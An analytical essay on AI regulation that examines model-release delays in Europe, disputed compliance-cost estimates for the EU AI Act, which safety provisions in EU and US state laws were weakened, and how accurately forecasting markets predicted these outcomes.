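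The delays rarely kept Europeans from the most capable model. The UK never had to wait for the model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on that model as soon as Americans could. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have become rarer overall, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies released every public model in both markets without delay.

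GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a model. This counts against claims that the act had already cut Europe off from AI models, but it is weak evidence about the act's future effects. The duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

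The study's judgements about causes depend partly on companies' public statements, and a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to blame the rules. In October 2024 OpenAI launched a voice feature for ChatGPT in the UK but not in the EU. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), OpenAI reportedly blamed the AI Act, and press reports pointed to the act's ban on inferring people's emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, and OpenAI released the feature across the EU later that month.

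A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European regulation for the absence of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, from the EU and the UK. OpenAI released Sora in both markets the following month. The UK had no AI act, so an AI act cannot explain the delay there.

The study also leaves out other developers and counts releases rather than economic losses. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute presents the study as evidence that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers did not measure adoption. A business that waits ten weeks for one model can usually use another in the meantime.

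GovAI thinks American security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. It cites the American export order of June 2026 and models that developers released only to selected organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

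### Where the compliance figures come from

The best-known cost estimate in the EU debate is about €29,000 a year for each high-risk system. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced it for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements. They estimated how long each task would take, priced the time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

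| Requirement | Hours of work | Purchases and extra staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | None | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | None | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the system's development cost. But companies already do some of this work, such as testing whether their products are accurate. After allowing for this and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues reduced the estimate for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629. The Commission's figure was only €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the provider, according to *Impact assessment/Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board.

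The estimate could also be too low. Most of the experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, a criticism that Axel Voss (2022) repeated. Doubling all the labour costs would raise the total from €29,277 to about €53,000. The researchers also left out the cost of external legal advice.

Journalists still use the original figure. In October 2026, more than a year before the first high-risk duties begin, Song (2026) reported a cost of €29,300 per system on the Korean news site Wikitree.

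### How €2 billion became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller said in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that this prediction was based on the Commission's impact assessment. The think tank CEPS, which had led the research for the Commission, replied that Mueller had misused its study.

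The total compliance cost depends on four numbers: spending on AI, the share of systems that count as high-risk, the compliance cost as a share of spending, and the share of the required work that companies already do. Under the higher of the study's two market forecasts, EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 would be about €182 billion. Multiplying that by a compliance cost of 17.2% gives €31.3 billion, close to Mueller's figure. But this calculation treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that companies do none of the required work already.

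| Share of systems covered | Cost if companies do none of the work already | Cost after allowing for existing work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |

The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of systems to be high-risk, and the study assumed 10%. Mueller argued that more than a third of the economy outside finance would be high-risk, but CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) points out that the act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, the high-risk category includes software that grades students but not software that plans the timetable.

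The 10% figure was also only an assumption. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), Germany's appliedAI Institute classified 18% of 106 business systems as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, while 40% were unclear. Those shares would put the five-year cost between €4.4 billion and €14 billion, after allowing for existing work. Mueller was therefore right to say, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

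These totals leave out the cost of checking that a system complies. Adding it raises the study's central estimate from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion. But the researchers assumed that an outside body would examine every system. For most listed uses, including hiring, the final act lets providers check their own systems.

The predicted fall in investment has even weaker support. It seems to be based on the 17% compliance cost and the assumption that each euro spent on compliance is a euro less invested in AI. The real effect could be smaller or larger, depending on how many projects are still worth doing at the higher cost.

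The high-risk duties had not begun by 2025, so they had not cost companies €31 billion. Companies may have spent money preparing for them, but the duties' full cost will not be known before 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 amendment delayed the duties without fixing what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems.

### The cost for a ten-person company

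Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The figure includes a quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. A medical software expert at Philips gave the researchers the underlying estimate, which was for a company with 100 employees and no such system. At the top of the range, that company would pay €330,050 at the start and €71,400 a year afterwards. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure was the maximum possible cost, for a company twice the size of the small businesses Mueller was describing.

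The study's method can be applied to the ten-person company described earlier, which builds a tool for ranking job applicants. Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and the other half as proportional to the number of employees. A ten-person company would therefore pay 55% of what a 100-person company would for these items. The figures below leave out external audits, because the act does not require them for hiring tools.

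| First-year cost | No quality management system | System already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the five requirements | €29,300 | €18,600 |
| Setting up or updating the quality management system | €46,000–90,000 | €4,800 |
| Information security system | €16,500 | €16,500 |
| Documentation for the product | €5,500–16,500 | €5,500–16,500 |
| Full-time employee to maintain the quality system | €62,400 | No extra cost |
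| Total | €160,000–215,000 | €45,000–56,000 |

If the company had €1 million in annual sales and no quality management system, it would face costs of 16% to 21% of those sales in the first year. That could easily persuade it to build something else. The act lets small companies use a simpler system, so the company might not need a full-time employee to maintain it, and it could reuse the system for its next product. Still, the cost argument is much stronger for this company than for the European economy as a whole.

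Critics have since cited higher costs than the study did. For a company with 50 employees and no quality management system, the study estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a company of that size at €320,000 to €600,000.

Estimates of savings can mislead too. Eunews (2025) reported that simpler documentation and similar relief for smaller firms would save at least €225 million a year. In the European Commission's breakdown, almost all of that came from abolishing the duty to train staff in AI, a duty that Parliament later partly restored. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised €5 billion in savings by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package of digital laws, not just the AI Act.

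### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Altman threatened to leave Europe, but he withdrew the threat within about two days. That September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, and it later added others in Paris, Brussels and Munich. It signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

OpenAI's expansion shows that the law Europe adopted did not drive the company out. It is weaker evidence about how the company would have responded to the draft Altman criticised, because he was worried that the EU would classify ChatGPT itself as high-risk, which the final act does not do. A threat to leave can also succeed without anyone leaving, if lawmakers remove the rule that prompted it.

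Cédric O's warning that the act could "kill" Mistral has not come true either. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. In 2024, before those duties applied, its German counterpart Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models. Neither case shows how Parliament's stricter 2023 text would have affected these companies, because that text never became law.

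There is no good evidence so far that SB 53 has driven developers out of California, though eleven months is a short time to judge. There is also little reason to expect it, because a developer that left but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to comply. OpenAI's prediction that SB 1047 would drive people away cannot be tested, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

Any future count of departures will have to consider why each company moved. In July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Elon Musk announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas. He blamed a law on gender identity in schools, and a month later he supported SB 1047. Someone who looked only at when and where companies moved could easily have mistaken his announcement for a reaction to the AI bill.

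Companies also have cheaper options than leaving. Meta has withheld individual models from Europe while still running Facebook and Instagram there, and xAI sued over Colorado's law. A forecast that covers only relocations will leave out most of these responses.

### Investment after the GDPR

The closest precedent for the AI Act's economic effects is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Both are broad EU laws with high potential fines and compliance costs that weigh more on small firms. Several economists have compared changes after the GDPR took effect with trends elsewhere.

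In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. An unrelated boom in American investment would also appear in the results as a European decline.

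Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many apps never find users, but developers can't tell in advance which will succeed, so fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. The researchers estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

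A third study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), used records from a large cloud provider. It found that after two years EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The effect was like a 20% rise in the cost of data.

Together these studies make it hard to argue that European digital regulation has no economic cost, but how far they apply to AI rules depends on the provision. They apply best to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which, like the GDPR, impose fixed costs on small firms and leave them unsure what regulators will accept. But the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the high-risk duties cover a limited list of uses. The GDPR also restricts the use of data that many apps relied on for advertising income, while most of the AI Act's duties require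 checks and documents.

The GDPR studies provide very little evidence about the effects of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Those laws place their main duties on a few large developers, so they could hardly discourage thousands of small firms as the GDPR did. They might still affect start-ups indirectly if large developers released fewer models, but the studies did not examine that.

### Can rules increase adoption?

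Supporters of regulation argue that people and businesses will use AI more if they trust it. Taylor Wessing suggested that a company that delays a product to comply may earn more in the end because customers trust it. The Commission also expected the AI Act to increase trust, and British MPs made the same argument for a domestic law in November 2026.

Surveys give this argument limited support. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it. But 66% already used it regularly, so many people use AI without trusting it. Cautious buyers such as hospitals may behave differently.

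AI use among European firms has grown quickly since the AI Act passed. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The prospect of regulation clearly did not stop this growth, but better and cheaper models are a more likely cause of it than trust in a law whose main obligations had not yet taken effect.

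Research on medical devices offers better evidence because it measured how innovation responded to changes in liability. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The likely reason is that doctors who can be sued will pay for safer equipment. Similarly, an employer that is liable for a biased hiring tool has a reason to buy a tested tool.

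Liability can also have the opposite effect if it falls on a supplier that earns little from the risky product. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the same economists studied medical implants after lawsuits led large chemical companies to stop supplying materials for them. Patents for implants fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices. This supports the objection to SB 1047 that liability would lead developers to release fewer open models.

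## Which provisions gave way, and what forecasters can learn

Lawmakers gave up many safety provisions long before anyone could test the predictions of economic harm. The table compares each final text with the baseline in its second row. Where another draft makes a better baseline, that draft is listed in the cell. "Removed" is the strongest form of "weakened", and a dash means the provision was not at issue. † marks a loss with another explanation at least as strong as competitiveness, or with no recorded reason.

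| Provision | European Union | California | New York | Colorado | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | AI Act as amended, July 2026 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 26-189, May 2026 | None |
| Baseline | Parliament's text, June 2023 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 24-205, May 2024 | Labour's promises and planned short bill, 2024 |
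| Scope | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Mixed | Never enacted |
| Testing and impact assessment | Weakened | Mixed | Strengthened | Removed | Never enacted |
| Outside audit | Removed (draft of November 2023) | Removed | Removed (draft of March 2025) | – | – |
| Published safety plan | – | Retained | Strengthened | – | – |
| Incident reporting | Strengthened | Weakened | Weakened | Removed | – |
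| Whistleblower protection | – | Weakened | Removed† (draft of March 2025) | – | – |
| Liability for harm | Removed† (proposed directive of 2022) | Removed | Removed† (draft of March 2025) | Removed† | – |
| Fines and enforcement | Mixed | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened† | – |
| Dedicated regulator | Strengthened (act of 2024) | Removed | Strengthened | – | – |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | – | Removed | Removed† | – | – |
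| Bans on particular uses | Mixed | – | – | – | Retained |
| Starting date | Weakened† (act of 2024) | Retained (SB 53 as signed) | Weakened† | Weakened† | – |

The New York entry on liability refers to a clause that legislators cut before the bill passed. According to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a December 2025 blog post, the first draft would have let the state "pierce the corporate veil", or hold a company's owners responsible for what the company did.

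Of the 40 verdicts in the table, 26 are losses. Lawmakers removed 13 provisions and weakened another 13. They kept or strengthened eight, and four results are mixed. The British government never enacted the other two, which it had promised or planned. Nine of the losses are marked †, and competitiveness is the most likely explanation for the remaining 17.

Six of the nine marked losses concern liability or starting dates. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) cites both late standards and compliance costs as reasons for the EU's postponement. None of the three lost audit duties is marked. Outside audits are therefore the best example of a safety provision that competitiveness arguments defeated, although opponents also used other arguments against them.

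### Which kinds of provision give way

One might expect liability, outside audits, new regulators and early start dates to be weakened or dropped most often, because they cost companies money or reduce their control. Incident reporting, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and narrow bans seem easier to accept.

| Provision | Removed or weakened | Removed outright |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | 4 of 4 | 4 |
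| Outside audit | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Dedicated regulator | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Starting date | 3 of 4 | Not applicable |
| Total for these four | 11 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| Incident reporting | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Published safety plan | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Bans on particular uses | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Total for these four | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

As expected, the provisions that looked vulnerable gave way more often than the others (79% of cases against 50%), but the pattern is weak. If the kind of provision made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test). The gap in outright removals, 8 of 10 against 2 of 10, would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But both probabilities are calculated as if the laws were independent, and New York copied most of its final text from California.

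Regulators are the clearest exception. Only California dropped one, while New York and the EU strengthened theirs. A forecaster who assumed that campaigns against regulation always weaken the regulator would have been wrong in two of these three cases.

Whistleblower protection did worse than expected, with losses in both states where it was at issue. With only two states, that may be bad luck. According to CSIS, the Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts bills on frontier models include such protection.

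Incident reporting usually survives, but in a weaker form. Three of the four laws contain a reporting duty, but California and New York both narrowed what counts as an incident. The EU was stricter. Its code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A forecast of whether a law will include incident reporting should therefore also cover what the law will count as an incident.

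Cost to companies explains part of the pattern, but CSIS's explanation fits the table at least as well: the American bills that became law mostly require what leading developers already do. Many developers were publishing safety plans before any state required it, so a duty to publish one changed little. But few had agreed to let an outsider judge their compliance every year. SB 1047 also went beyond normal practice by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

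### How much the table depends on its baselines

SB 1047 is a demanding baseline for California because it was a different bill from SB 53. If we compare the final law with the July 2025 draft of SB 53 instead, three removals drop out of the table, because that draft contained no liability for catastrophes, no new regulator and no ban on releasing dangerous models. The verdict on testing changes from mixed to weakened, since the final law lets developers keep some assessments confidential. By this count, lawmakers removed or weakened 24 of the 37 remaining provisions, or 65%, the same share as with SB 1047 as the baseline. The verdicts on outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblowers and fines do not change.

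New York's results depend more on which earlier text the final law is compared with. Measured against the near-copy of SB 53 that Hochul proposed in December 2025, most of the state's provisions would count as retained or strengthened. One way around this problem is to compare a law with several earlier texts. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) codes the final duties in one chapter of the Act and compares them with earlier proposals.

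The choice of laws also matters. The table covers the most fiercely contested laws, which probably lost more than bills that attracted little lobbying, and it leaves out Illinois, which kept its audits. But it also leaves out the losses in Virginia and Texas.

### What forecasters predicted

Few people made public forecasts about these laws, and nearly all the forecasts were about whether a bill would pass rather than what it would contain. Most come from Manifold, where users trade with play money, and Metaculus, where they submit probabilities. A typical question had fewer than a hundred participants.

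The forecasts on SB 1047 were good by the end. On 20 September 2024, nine days before Newsom vetoed the bill, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance that he would sign the bill, and a 6% chance that it would become law without his signature.

The market had been less sure earlier. A discussion thread, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, compared the market's estimate with a base rate of about 15%. One participant put the chance at 80%, arguing that the base rate was a poor guide because the bill was unusually controversial and Nancy Pelosi had denounced it. That reasoning proved right, since a governor's overall veto rate comes mostly from uncontroversial bills.

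Manifold's traders also appeared to doubt that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. They saw only a 12% chance that, if it passed, at least two AI organisations would move significant operations out of the state and blame the bill. Because the bill was vetoed, this forecast could not be tested.

The forecasts on the RAISE Act were less steady. In Manifold's market *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, the chance that the bill would become law was 63% in August 2025. It reached 80% on 8 December, then fell to 43% by 16 December, three days before Hochul signed the bill.

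Part of the fall came from an unclear question. On 11 December, after news of Hochul's rewrite, the market's creator ruled that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act becoming law. But the price also fell, to 49%, on Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, which required only a signature, so some traders must have feared a veto too.

After Hochul signed, the creator of the first market still could not tell whether she had signed the bill his market covered. In January he asked Claude and ChatGPT to compare the old and new texts. Both answered that they were the same bill, so Manifold recorded that it had become law. The 80% forecast therefore looks good, but by then the bill had lost its ban on releasing dangerous models and nine tenths of its maximum fines.

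| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | EU Parliament agrees its position on the AI Act before 16 June | 62% | Yes |
| 20 September 2024 | SB 1047 becomes law | 23% | No |
| 31 January 2025 | California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 51% | Yes |
| 31 January 2025 | New York passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | 25% | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | RAISE Act becomes law by 1 January 2026 | 63% | Yes |
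| 8 December 2025 | Same | 80% | Yes |
| 16 December 2025 | Same | 43% | Yes |
| 24 November 2025 | Federal law overrides state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | 38% | Not so far |
| 24 March 2026 | Same | 24% | Not so far |

The European figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), and the two from January 2025 appear with Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*. California's 51% was barely better than chance, and New York's 25% was much too low. Traders may have given too much weight to the recent veto of SB 1047, when a milder bill was more likely to follow.

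After SB 53 passed the legislature in September 2025, the Center for AI Safety correctly expected, in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, that Newsom would be more likely to sign it than SB 1047, because it required only transparency and followed his own working group's advice. A year earlier, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi had wrongly inferred from the veto message that Newsom would next regulate particular uses of AI. SB 53 instead regulated the most capable models, as SB 1047 would have. Governors' stated reasons for a veto may be a poor guide to what they will sign later.

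The other forecasts on the EU are little evidence of foresight. Improve the News' *EU Agrees on Landmark AI Regulation Deal* reported that Metaculus users put the chance that the AI Act would regulate foundation models at 95%, but negotiators had already announced that it would. A forecast would have been more useful in mid-November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were trying to remove the duties on these models. The last forecast in Schoenegger (2021), *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, was only nine days off the date of the act's passage, but the legislative timetable was almost settled by then. There seems to have been no prominent question on whether the EU would postpone the high-risk duties, the most important change to the act since its adoption.

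The forecasting record on the 2025 moratorium is also thin. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) lists a crowd forecast of 3% for a Senate bill containing the moratorium. That figure had not changed for a month, so it probably dates from after the Senate voted the moratorium down. Forecasts on a later federal override are clearly dated, but Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* had only 13 traders in March 2026. Sceptics could still be wrong about the override, but Congress has less than a month left to pass it.

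### The "Brussels Effect" forecast

An older forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), dealt with the content of laws. In August 2022, while the AI Act was still in draft, it predicted that parts of the act would spread beyond Europe. This "Brussels Effect" could work in two ways. Companies might sell EU-compliant products everywhere because a separate version for other markets would cost more. Other governments might also copy the rules, whether because they admired them or to make trade easier. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both were likely for parts of the act. They expected China to copy more than the United States would, and thought American legislation was unlikely to be stricter than Europe's.

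The prediction about companies is still mostly untested. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it was strongest for high-risk systems such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers. The duties for these systems have not begun, so companies have had little reason to redesign their products.

The prediction that other governments would copy the EU has done poorly in the jurisdictions compared here. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to the EU's approach to high-risk systems, but the state has since replaced it. Britain has no AI act. CSIS doubts that a Brussels Effect explains the similarities between European and American rules on frontier models. It notes that US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold before the EU did, and that the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was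 a vice-chair of a group drafting the EU's code of practice and a co-author of the report that shaped SB 53. Countries outside this comparison may have copied more. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk one.

The forecast that American law would be less strict than the EU's has held so far at the federal level, since Congress has passed no comparable act. It is less accurate for the states. The AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, but Illinois requires outside audits and the AI Act does not.

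Siegmann and Anderljung also briefly mentioned that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones. This "California Effect" has been the more accurate prediction. New York adopted most of SB 53's wording, and members of Congress borrowed its safety plans. Governments seem to have copied the milder text more readily than the stricter one.

### Rules for the next forecast

A forecaster should estimate the fate of each clause separately from the fate of the bill. According to the blog post on the RAISE Act, Hochul had required later changes, called chapter amendments, to either one bill in seven or one in three, depending on the count. In December 2025, a reader could have combined those rates with the market's 80% chance of passage to estimate a chance of between 53% (0.8 × 2/3) and 69% (0.8 × 6/7) that the June text would become law unchanged. In fact, she replaced nearly all of it. Both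 amendment rates were much too low for this bill because they included many bills that nobody opposed.

Forecasting questions about clauses need precise wording. Manifold's question *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* became ambiguous when senators turned a ban on state AI laws into a financial penalty. The question's creator decided that a penalty of $500 million per state would not count as a ban but that $40 billion might. A better question would have specified the words that had to remain in the bill.

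The law in force two years after signing may differ from the signed text, so it deserves a separate forecast. The EU, Colorado and New York all rewrote important parts of their laws within two years of signing or entry into force, while California has not changed SB 53 in 14 months. The rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so that a short record never gives a probability of 0% or 100%. For these four cases, it gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or a 67% chance of an important change within two years. Such a change may not weaken every part of a law, since the EU's changes also added new bans.

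A company based in the jurisdiction has the most influence when it has access to senior officials and a clause would affect its own plans. Such a company makes the clause more likely to be dropped, but it may not stop the law. The duties that Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed in 2023 became binding anyway.

When a milder law exists elsewhere, a disputed bill will most likely end up close to that law's text, usually with a few additions. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and added a regulator, so a forecast that it would copy SB 53 exactly would have been wrong. A milder law is also less likely to be copied once a large state has passed a stricter one. For example, the next state to consider outside audits can copy Illinois instead of California.

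Finally, forecasters should allow for incidents that reverse the pressure to weaken AI laws. In 2026 such incidents led to new bans in the EU and to stricter proposals in Washington and London, but those proposals have not become law. Incidents therefore justify a large increase in the estimated chance that someone will propose a strict rule, and a smaller increase in the chance that it will take effect. They help a strict rule most when a bill already moving through the legislature can be amended to include it.

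### A worked example: will an audit duty survive?

Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill in January 2027 that would make frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2029. Illinois already requires such audits, and a large developer with offices in the legislator's state and regular access to its governor opposes the audit requirement.

The audit requirement has to stay in the bill until the governor signs it, and then stay in law until 2029. The table shows three lost audit requirements, but California lost its requirement twice, in SB 1047 and in SB 53. Adding Illinois makes five drafts with compulsory audits, one of which kept them. By the rule of succession, the estimated chance that a draft keeps its audits is (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%.

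There are too few audit laws to calculate a rate for the period after signing, so the best substitute is how often enacted laws kept their central duties. The EU and California kept theirs, though the EU postponed some. Colorado dropped its duty of care, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases. Adding one success and one failure to this record of two out of four gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%. Multiplying 2/7 by 1/2 gives a starting estimate of 1/7, or about 14% (odds of 1 to 6).

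The Illinois law should raise the odds considerably. Large developers will already be paying auditors there, so a second state's requirement adds less cost, and the argument against a patchwork of state laws now supports matching Illinois as much as matching California. Tripling the odds to 1 to 2 seems reasonable.

The developer's hostility should lower the odds, but not by much. Companies opposed the audits in most of the drafts that lost them, so the base rate already includes ordinary opposition. The only new factor is this company's unusual access to the governor. Halving the odds makes them 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the audit duty survives to its starting date.

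The 20% is very uncertain. If we assume every survival rate was equally likely beforehand, one success in five drafts gives a 90% interval of 6% to 58% for the true rate. Repeating the calculation with those limits gives a final estimate between 5% and 38%, and that range doesn't include uncertainty in the other numbers.

The choice of cases matters nearly as much. The calculation counts Illinois twice, as a past case and as a precedent, and removing it from the base rate lowers the estimate to 12%. Michigan's HB 4668 also contains compulsory audits. If Michigan enacted them, the extra case would raise the estimate to 26%. The adjustments are also matters of judgement. A forecaster who only doubled the odds for Illinois and cut them to a third for the developer would get 10%.

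News about the bill should change the estimate more than further work on the base rate would. California's Assembly removed the audits from SB 53 eight days before the final vote, so the estimate should be revisited during the last round of amendments. If the governor signed the bill with its audits intact, the forecast would only have to cover the period until 2029, and the estimate would rise to 60% with the same adjustments.
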